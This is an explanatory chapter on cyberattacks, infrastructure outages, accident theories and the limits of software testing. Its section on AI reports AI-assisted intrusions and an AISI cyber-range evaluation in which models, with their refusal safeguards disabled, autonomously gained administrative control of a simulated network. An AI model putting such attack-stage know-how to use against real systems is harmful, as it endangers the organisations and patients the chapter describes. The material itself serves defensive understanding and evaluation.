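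The equipment had faults that can also cause accidents. The French fridges hit in an earlier wave of attacks were misconfigured, as they were open to the internet and still had their default passwords, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Copeland, a manufacturer, found a vulnerability in controllers it no longer made. There may also have been a specification gap, because a controller that refused to set a fridge to 150°C would have limited the damage, although an intruder might still have switched the cooling off.

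A security compromise occurs when someone without authority uses a vulnerability to read, change, stop or control a system. It requires both a vulnerability and an intruder who exploits it, so a default password can stay in place for years without causing harm.

### From entry to effect

Most attacks go through three stages. The first is entry, in which the intruder gets into some part of the system, perhaps through a bug, an exposed device or an employee's stolen password. The part they enter is often unimportant in itself, such as a hospital receptionist's computer that cannot control an infusion pump.

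In the second stage, the intruder seeks wider access. Computers in one organization usually accept connections from each other more readily than from outside, and some accounts can control many machines. The intruder tries to get from the receptionist's computer to one of these accounts, such as the one technicians use to manage the pumps.

The third stage is the effect, in which the intruder might copy patients' records, lock the staff out or change a dose. This often requires no further vulnerability, because the system is working as designed. Refrigeration controllers are supposed to change the temperature when someone with the password tells them to, so a test of whether they obey commands correctly would have found nothing wrong.

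Defenders can interrupt an attack at any stage. If the hospital keeps its pumps on a separate network, an intruder who steals a receptionist's password may be unable to reach them. If its security staff notice unusual activity during the second stage, they can disconnect the affected machines before the intruder reaches a pump.

### Why an attack differs from an accident

Suppose a programmer leaves a maintenance password in a program, and anyone who enters it gains full control. The password is 64 bits long, so there are 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that received a million random inputs a second would receive the password by chance about once in 585,000 years. Among a million such machines, this would happen about once every seven months, and engineers might well blame it on a flipped bit.

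An attacker who knows a program's password needs only one attempt, while blind guessing would do no better than chance. Attackers can study the program until they find the password, or buy it from someone who has. If they publish it, anyone can use it against every copy of the program.

The Therac-25's race condition rarely caused trouble in ordinary use, but the staff at Tyler could trigger it at will once they knew the keystrokes.

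Failure rates measured in normal use are therefore poor evidence of how a system will fare under attack. A manufacturer's pumps could run for ten million hours without an overdose and still all contain the maintenance password. Attackers also choose when to act, so one intruder could stop pumps in different hospitals at the same time, which rarely happens by accident.

Counting past attacks is informative, but the count depends on who wants to attack and what tools they have, and both can change quickly. Security specialists therefore often measure how much time, skill and money a capable attacker would need to compromise a system. Even if the attack would take a lot of all three, the system is not safe from a government willing to commit those resources.

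### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it.

The plant used centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate the kind of uranium needed for nuclear fuel or weapons. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems consultant Langner (2013) analyzed in detail how Stuxnet attacked them. According to Help Net Security's summary of the analysis, *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, Stuxnet had two routines, both meant to damage the centrifuges' rotors. The more complex one was meant to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and the other changed their speed.

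While Stuxnet interfered with the pressure, it showed the plant's operators recordings of earlier, normal readings. This deception was deliberate, unlike the Therac-25's accidental false readings. A safeguard that relies on people noticing a problem is much weaker when an intruder controls what they see.

The amount of damage Stuxnet caused at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this model often broke, but not usually in such numbers. Their preliminary assessment was that Stuxnet could have been responsible. Nobody is known to have been injured.

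Stuxnet also infected many computers outside Natanz, but it did little harm there because it was designed to act only on equipment arranged like the plant's.

### NotPetya and the trusted supplier

On June 27, 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine, where many businesses used an accounting program called M.E.Doc. Intruders had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc and hidden NotPetya in its updates. Customers installed the updates because they trusted the supplier.

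Once inside a company, NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine and made the data on each one unreadable. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid had no way to recover their files. It spread around the world through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx also suffered badly. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

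According to US prosecutors, NotPetya also left the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania without their computer systems for surgery, cardiology and radiology for about a week.

The US and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, but Russia denied responsibility. Ukraine was the apparent target, and it is not clear whether the attackers wanted the program to spread so far. The Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack on the same day, which suggests that the attackers did not fully control the program.

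About three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a patch, or software fix, for one of the vulnerabilities that the malware exploited. Companies that had not installed the patch were easy to infect. But NotPetya could also steal passwords from one computer and use them to access others, so it could spread from an unpatched computer to a patched one in the same office.

Attackers can also reach a company through the provider that manages its computers. Sophos, a security firm, investigated a case in which attackers used an email to trick an administrator at one such provider, obtained the administrator's login details, and used them to launch ransomware attacks on the provider's customers. Ransomware makes a victim's files unreadable so that the attacker can demand money to restore them. The customers were not at fault, except perhaps for giving the provider more access than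 it needed.

If a supplier has 100 customers, an intruder may need to break in once instead of 100 times. An intruder who takes over a supplier that can change millions of machines at once can damage them all. The supplier can also do this by mistake, as the CrowdStrike crash showed. Customers can reduce both risks by limiting what a supplier may change and how quickly.

### The attack on Synnovis

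Sophos attributed the attacks on the provider's customers to someone working with Qilin, a criminal group based in Russia. Qilin was also behind the June 3, 2024, ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs the laboratories that test blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London.

The attack affected almost all of Synnovis's computer systems, and the company did not restore the last of its services until late autumn, according to Synnovis (2025). Provisional figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) show that by September 22, the two most affected hospital groups had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Sixteen weeks after the attack, the health service was still appealing for donors with type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients when they cannot quickly match blood types.

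One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital group's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The hospital did not claim that the patient would otherwise have lived, and it did not release the date of the death or the patient's age.

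BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* cites Health Service Journal figures that link nearly 600 incidents to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with severe harm in one case, moderate harm in 14, and low harm in the rest. Most patients waited longer, and the delay badly hurt a few of them. These cases are probably a better guide to the usual effect of such an attack than the single death.

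The laboratory's failure disrupted the care of patients several miles away, without the intruders having to touch any hospital equipment. Qilin told the BBC that it was "sorry" for the harm but "not to blame", and presented the attack as a political protest. The group may not have planned the patient's death, but it deliberately stopped a service that hospitals depended on.

The attack still had consequences after the laboratories were restored, because Qilin had also stolen patients' data. Investigators needed more than a year to work out what it had taken. In June 2026 another hospital group, in Essex, confirmed that the theft had affected its patients, as Scroxton (2026) reported in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*.

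### How AI has changed attack and defence

People used to need great skill and patience to find vulnerabilities in large programs. By late 2026, AI models could do much of this work. In April, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers can fix such a flaw before a criminal finds it, which Chichester, an official at the British NCSC, described as one of the real benefits of the new models. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Chichester said the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

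The models have continued to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which OpenAI's models looked for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, Elite.

Attackers can use the same skill. Google has disrupted a campaign that used an AI-developed method of exploiting a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the British NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. In these attacks, AI models operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and decide what to try next. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and ordinary attackers could have done the same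 things, but the AI-assisted attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

In late November, a cyber-attack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, to take some online services down, but payments continued. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not identified the tools, and the investigation is continuing. The online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, came back on December 2, but other services were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

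An attack can do damage without AI. Experts saw no evidence that AI was used in the attacks on supermarket fridges, where a default password could be enough to gain access.

### The December 2026 cyber-range test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route through it.

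AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Security specialists from SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range had no planted route through it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

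On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the machines in the research part of the network, and they received no instructions on how to achieve it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
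| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The models tested their own hypotheses, combined information from different machines, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A wrongly configured router made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The models still had no login details, but they started in the position of an intruder who was already inside, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results are therefore good evidence about the second and third stages of an attack, but weak evidence about entry. The error also shows how easily a misconfiguration can persist, even in a network that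 specialists had designed to be secure.

The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an intrusion. During a 15-hour run, an alert security team would have had many chances to notice the model and disconnect machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

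In other ways the range may have been harder to break into than a real network, because it was small and had no real users to make mistakes and no old, forgotten machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

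The cost may matter more than the success rate. If a skilled person charged $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of work. Many organizations are safe partly because no skilled attacker has thought them worth the effort, and an attack at that price is worth trying against far more of them. OpenAI can refuse or monitor such use of its own models, but developers cannot do this for models that people download and run themselves. Haigh expects downloadable models with similar abilities to appear during 2027.

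### Whether defenders or attackers gain

Defenders may gain in the end because they have several advantages. A software company can search its own source code for vulnerabilities and fix them before they reach customers. An attacker has to find each vulnerability and use it without being caught, but a single patch can protect everyone who installs it. If nobody adds new code to a program, the number of vulnerabilities in it can only fall as developers fix them. AI can also help defenders strengthen their systems and detect intruders, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

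This argument assumes that developers fix vulnerabilities faster than they add new ones. They constantly add code, and AI now writes much of it. In the Python and Java comparisons, AI-written code had more security problems than human-written code. But companies can have another model check that code before release, so the outcome depends on whether they do.

Finding a vulnerability does not remove it from the machines people use. A patch may also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer fixed.

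If attackers take two days to turn a new patch into an attack, a careful company that installs the patch after three days is exposed for one day, and a slow company that takes 30 days is exposed for 28. If AI cuts the attackers' work to two hours, the careful company's exposure almost triples, to 70 hours, while the slow company's rises by only about 7%. Faster attacks therefore remove much of the benefit of patching quickly. The slow company was already exposed for weeks but may have escaped because attackers had no time for it, which is less likely when attacks are automated and take little effort.

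Security agencies seem to accept parts of both cases. In June 2026 the cyber agency heads of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued a joint warning. According to ramsac's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, they expect AI to strengthen defence over time but worry about the attackers' pace in the near term. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the time for applying critical patches was falling from days to minutes, according to Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026). After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organizations to install patches within hours.

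Releasing security changes quickly has its own dangers, as Cloudflare's rushed change of December 5, 2025, showed. A staged release limits the damage from a bad patch, but it leaves the last machines to be updated exposed for longer. A company can shorten each stage, but it will then miss more of the failures that are slow to appear.

The defenders' case is probably stronger for a web browser that updates itself, since its maker can find and fix a vulnerability and reach most users within days. It is much weaker for equipment that hospitals, factories and shops keep for decades. Danfoss, which made some of the hacked refrigeration controllers, said that most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received security updates. An AI model that found every vulnerability in these products would help only the attackers, unless the owners disconnected or replaced them. Haigh advises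 disconnecting or replacing any internet-facing system that nobody can patch or monitor, and assuming until then that intruders may already be inside.

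## How separate faults combine into one accident

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. Microsoft ruled out an attack. The bug responsible had been on its servers for more than three months, but it caused trouble only when a shortage of machines coincided with extra traffic from another service and the busiest hours of the American day. The next day, trouble in a telecommunications network grounded most flights in the United States. The companies involved still disagree about whether any part of that network failed.

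### The Microsoft 365 outage

Exchange Online is part of Microsoft 365, which also includes the chat and meeting service Teams. Users' requests pass through a gateway, a large group of servers that forwards them to the right service. Microsoft runs two gateways of different designs so that many services can switch to one if the other has problems.

ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of the platform, explained the outage. The times below are in UTC and come from El Cronista (2026), Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

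| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft starts installing a fix on its gateway servers. The fix contains the bug and reaches every region within several weeks |
| November 11 | Nearly 14% of one gateway's server capacity goes out of service |
| November 12, 01:07 | Teams traffic switches automatically to that gateway, which also carries Exchange Online. Over the next hours, isolated servers fail in some regions |
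| 16:20 | The outage begins, during the peak in US traffic |
| About 18:20 | More than 80% of the servers have stopped responding |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that the overload comes from missing servers and not from extra users |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other repairs have not worked |
| November 13, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the gateway |
| 16:10 | The outage ends for users |
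| November 14, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The bug caused lock contention, in which tasks queue for the same lock. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared item, such as a list of open connections. Suppose each task holds the lock for a thousandth of a second, so at most 1,000 tasks can use it in a second. If each processor core needs the lock 100 times a second, a machine with eight cores makes 800 requests a second and works normally. A machine with 16 cores makes 1,600, and the queue grows until the machine freezes. Newer servers have more cores, but Microsoft's load tests concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

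Some invented figures show how the other conditions combined with the bug. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, each handling 60 requests a second. Each server could handle 100, but the bug makes it freeze at 85. With 14 servers out of service, the other 86 must handle about 70 requests each. Traffic from another service adds a fifth, bringing the load to about 84 each. A 2% rise at the busiest time of day then pushes them past 85, and the first server freezes. Its users move automatically to the other 85 servers, raising their load to more than 86 requests each. By the time half of the 86 servers have frozen, each remaining server receives about 171 requests a second, more than it could handle even without the bug.

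The real conditions would also have been harmless without the bug. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the combination of reduced capacity, Teams traffic and the American peak was within normal operating limits.

Moving users away from a failed server usually keeps such a service running, but this time it spread the overload. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units with barriers between them. These barriers should have confined the failure to a small area, but a "separate issue" that Lamanna did not describe prevented this, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

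Servers that came back froze again under the backlog of waiting requests. Microsoft could not quickly undo the change in the usual way because it was months old, so engineers had to write a new update, then take servers out of service in large groups to install it. Teams, unlike Exchange Online, could switch away from the faulty gateway, so it recovered much earlier.

Microsoft has given two explanations for the missing 14%. Lamanna attributed it to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report, four days later, blamed planned maintenance. The difference matters for prevention because a company can postpone maintenance, unlike a breakdown, when traffic moves.

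### Effects on hospitals and courts

Hospitals mostly kept treating patients but had trouble communicating. England's National Health Service (NHS) switched to other computer systems or paper records, according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. The GMB union said emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, which created a large backlog, although life-threatening call-outs seemed unaffected. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the NHS had rescheduled some operations because managers and medical staff could not reach each other. The outage also disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

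The effects varied between hospitals. Whittaker reported in *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* that Guy's and St Thomas' in London could not send or receive email but carried out procedures as planned, and that Leeds Teaching Hospitals said its clinical systems were working. Unity Health Toronto declared a "code grey", the signal for an infrastructure failure, but said patient care was unaffected.

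A judge in Manchester halted a trial and sent the jurors home, according to KSL's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider*. The UK Supreme Court could not receive email, though its online portal still worked, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Courts in Singapore and the Philippines also had problems, and several British police forces could not receive online crime reports.

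Most of this harm came from delays, whose effects are hard to assess so soon. After the attack on Synnovis, late test results seriously hurt a small number of patients. A late cancer referral could also seriously hurt a patient, but nobody would know for months.

### The flight ground stop

L3Harris, a contractor, runs the FAA's telecommunications network. On Friday, November 13, an upgrade at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, triggered about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed the network. The FAA halted nearly all departures for about five hours. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* in The Straits Times.

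L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct traffic through a network. It says a recent change from copper to fibre on one telephone line made the problem worse. One of the devices came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which says its product is not a router and "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer to change its software, but HPE says it is not that manufacturer. Cisco, which made the older routers, has declined to comment, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

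On December 1, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress several descriptions of the cause: a bad installation, a bad configuration and a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements combined at once. Those elements may have been the two types of equipment and the new fibre line. The same contractor had installed 68 similar HPE devices without problems.

Both failures involved routine work and equipment with a clean record, and in both a burst of traffic caused the damage. Microsoft found and removed a bug, but nobody has publicly identified a part of the FAA's network that everyone agrees was faulty. The FAA also had a safe state to fall back on, because aircraft that have not taken off can wait on the ground.

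### What "the cause" means if no part failed

A common test for a cause is whether the accident would have happened without it. By this test, the Microsoft outage had at least three causes. The servers would have coped without the bug, and they would probably also have coped that day if Teams had stayed on the other gateway or if the missing 14% had been available.

People usually pick the main cause from such a list by asking which item was abnormal. Moving traffic and taking servers out of service are normal, so it is reasonable to call the bug the main cause. But the bug doesn't explain why a failure in one unit could spread around the world, which depends on the barriers.

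This way of choosing fails for the ground stop if HPE and L3Harris are both right about their own work. Suppose one device repeats a request until it gets an answer, and another restarts whenever it receives too many requests. Each rule is sensible, and each device could pass every test its maker runs. Once someone connects them, the first device's requests make the second restart, so it never answers and the requests never stop. The fault is then in the combination, and it is a specification gap because nobody wrote down how the two devices had to behave together.

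Who pays also depends on which cause is blamed. L3Harris would be responsible for a wrong configuration, and the manufacturer for a bug in a router. The companies' statements are therefore weak evidence until independent investigators publish their findings. HPE's statement may be true without settling the cause, because a device that works exactly as configured may have a setting that its manufacturer should never have offered.

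### Four theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents however well people build and run them. These systems have what Perrow called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot follow. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains why Perrow thought better organization could not solve this. Centralizing control makes a system simpler but more tightly coupled, decentralizing control does the reverse, and no organization can centralize and decentralize at once.

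If Perrow is right, Microsoft's engineers should have struggled to understand the outage as it happened, and they did. They took three hours to discover that they were short of servers. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, while the information they needed was scattered across internal systems, according to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, which draws on a Reuters report about company memos. Perrow's theory also implies that Microsoft would have had a similar outage sooner or later even without the July bug, which is much harder to test because "sooner or later" could mean decades. The ground stop is closer to Perrow's idea of a normal accident, which he distinguished from accidents that begin with one broken component.

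The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which move and change size, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes people make at the time. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, may have been there for years. On this model, an investigator would expect to find weaknesses in several defences, as there were at Microsoft. The load tests used the wrong machines, the staged release never put the software under a heavy enough load, some of the spare capacity was missing, and the barriers failed.

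The Swiss cheese model is less helpful for the automatic redirection of users. Redirection was one of the defences, but it spread the failure from server to server, whereas a slice in the model can only let a failure through. The ground stop fits the model better in one respect, because a hole that opened only with a particular combination of equipment could easily have gone unnoticed during 68 successful installations.

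Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents, describes an accident in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) as a loss of control over a system. The system is a set of controllers, which may be programs, people or regulators. Each controller has to keep something within limits, such as a dose or the load on a server, and relies on a model of what it is controlling. Control can fail even when no part is broken, because nobody set the right limit, because information about the system is missing or late, or because the model no longer matches reality.

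At Microsoft, two controllers had false models. The redirection program treated the remaining servers as able to take more users, and the engineers at first mistook the high load for a surge in traffic. A limit was also missing. Microsoft's repair plan now includes load shedding, in which a gateway refuses some requests when its servers are nearly full. Leveson's account fits the ground stop best, because it allows HPE and L3Harris both to be right, and the question becomes who was responsible for limiting the traffic between their devices. The theory's weakness is that, after an accident, an analyst can almost always think of a limit that someone should have set, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting which system will fail next.

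Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began by studying organizations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's prediction, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which they called high-reliability organizations. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, such organizations put safety first, keep backups, train constantly and let the people closest to a problem make decisions. The Berkeley researchers' answer to Perrow is that a strong shared culture keeps these local decisions consistent with centrally set goals.

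A high-reliability organization would have treated the first isolated server failures on November 12 as a warning, and would have practised restarting a whole gateway. Microsoft's engineers received a high-priority alert only when the outage began, and the company's automatic recovery tools were not built for such a wide failure. The ground stop is a difficult case for the high-reliability school because air traffic control is one of its model cases. Its supporters could reply that the FAA kept aircraft on the ground when it lost its network, as a safe organization should. They could add that the FAA had already converted 3,700 lines from copper to fibre, mostly without interruption.

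Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile Perrow with the high-reliability school by considering how organizations change over time. A careful organization follows its procedures at first. Its good record then makes people complacent, and they adopt shortcuts that seem to work. If an emergency requires the old discipline, they no longer have it. Microsoft may be an example, because Lamanna reportedly said that the affected component had been through about ten years' worth of acceptable failures. Each time the system recovered, engineers had less reason to ask what would happen if it couldn't recover.

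Two accidents cannot show which theory is right, especially since all four can explain them afterwards. A fairer test would be to rank many networks in advance, for instance by how tightly coupled they are, and then count their outages over several years.

The theories still lead to different advice. Perrow's would support looser connections between the parts of the gateway. Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and partitioned capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). But Business Today reports that the company also wants to be able to send urgent security fixes to its whole network within an hour, compared with five or six days for an earlier fix. Sending fixes that quickly would, in Perrow's terms, couple the network more tightly.

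### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an infusion pump has three safeguards against an overdose, and each misses one overdose in 100. If their failures are independent, meaning that one failing doesn't make the others more likely to fail, one overdose in 1,000,000 gets past all three (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three. For example, all three safeguards might read the dose from the same place in memory, which sometimes holds the wrong number. A tenth of 1/100 is 1/1,000, so the shared cause lets through one overdose in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million times, so they hardly affect the total. The pump therefore lets through about 1,000 times as many overdoses as in the first calculation, even though each safeguard fails no more often than before.

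| Safeguards | How often all of them fail together |
|---|---|
| Three, with no shared cause | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four, with a tenth of failures shared by all four | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three, with a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |

When one cause makes several safeguards fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Adding another safeguard of the same kind does almost nothing to prevent this, but separating the safeguards from the shared cause can help a great deal. Microsoft's gateway had thousands of units, but they all had the July bug. Teams, however, could move to a gateway with a different design. The reserve unit on Ariane 5 ran the same software as the active one and shut down for the same reason. A company whose main and backup computers both ran CrowdStrike's program could have lost both at once.

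Designers rarely know what share of failures has a common cause. A hospital would have to see thousands of attempted overdoses before it could tell a pump that misses one in 1,000 from one that misses one in 1,000,000, because until then both pumps would probably have caught every one.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy for identical copies failing together is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and the majority result is used. It works as well as multiplying their failure probabilities suggests only if programmers who work separately also make mistakes independently.

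John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

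Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. In a group of three programs picked at random, two or more would fail together on about 37, roughly a nineteenth as many. If the failures had been independent, that number would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

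The students could make related mistakes without copying from each other because some parts of the problem were harder than others. For instance, some students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

A theoretical model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) explains why two programs can fail together more often than they would by chance, even when neither programmer influenced the other. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if the failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 1,000,000. But both programs fail on one in 100 of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall, or 100 times as often.

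Supporters of N-version programming objected that students had written the programs, without the rules that a real project would use to keep teams from making the same mistakes. Professional teams might well share fewer mistakes, so the figures from this experiment may not apply to an aircraft or a reactor. But we still can't assume that their mistakes would be independent, because professionals also find some inputs harder than others. All 27 programs also followed the same specification. If it had left out a kind of missile, every program could have ignored that missile, and voting would not have caught the error.

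## What testing and proof can and cannot exclude

Each of the 27 missile programs passed 200 tests before the experiment began, and 21 of them later failed. Engineers have two main ways to find such faults before a program can hurt anyone, testing and formal verification. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that the program meets its specification under stated assumptions. Testing uses the real system but covers only some of the situations that might arise, while a proof can cover all of them, but only as somebody has described them in mathematics.

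### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose an infusion pump fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. A team runs the pump for T hours and sees no failure. A pump with a high failure rate would probably have failed in that time, so the clean test is evidence against high rates. To put a number on this, the team can work out which failure rate would let a pump through the test only 5% of the time:

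e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

So if a pump runs for T hours without failing, the team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/T. This means that a pump with a higher rate would fail at least 95% of such tests. The probability that this pump is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand.

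The rule also works when T counts separate uses. The Therac-25 at Tyler treated more than 500 patients before its first overdose. Even if those treatments had been a fair test, they would have shown only that the machine overdosed fewer than about one patient in 167.

Some systems have to be far safer than that. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the most frequently quoted requirement is that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

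| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About four months |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | About 340 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 340,000 years |

A thousand machines running side by side would need about 340 years to complete 3 billion hours of testing. If one of them failed during that time, the team would need about 4.7 billion hours to reach the same conclusion.

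### Attempts to get round the problem

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined several possible shortcuts. One is to repair each bug that testing finds and predict the reliability of the repaired program from the trend. They applied this method to an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. (It is a coincidence that this matches the figure in the table, which comes from a different calculation.)

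Repairs bring diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new bug, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

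Another shortcut is to rely on N-version programming. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But they might fail together once in 10 million hours, and Butler and Finelli point out that a team could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. The team would then have evidence that seems to support a reliability figure about 1,000 times too optimistic.

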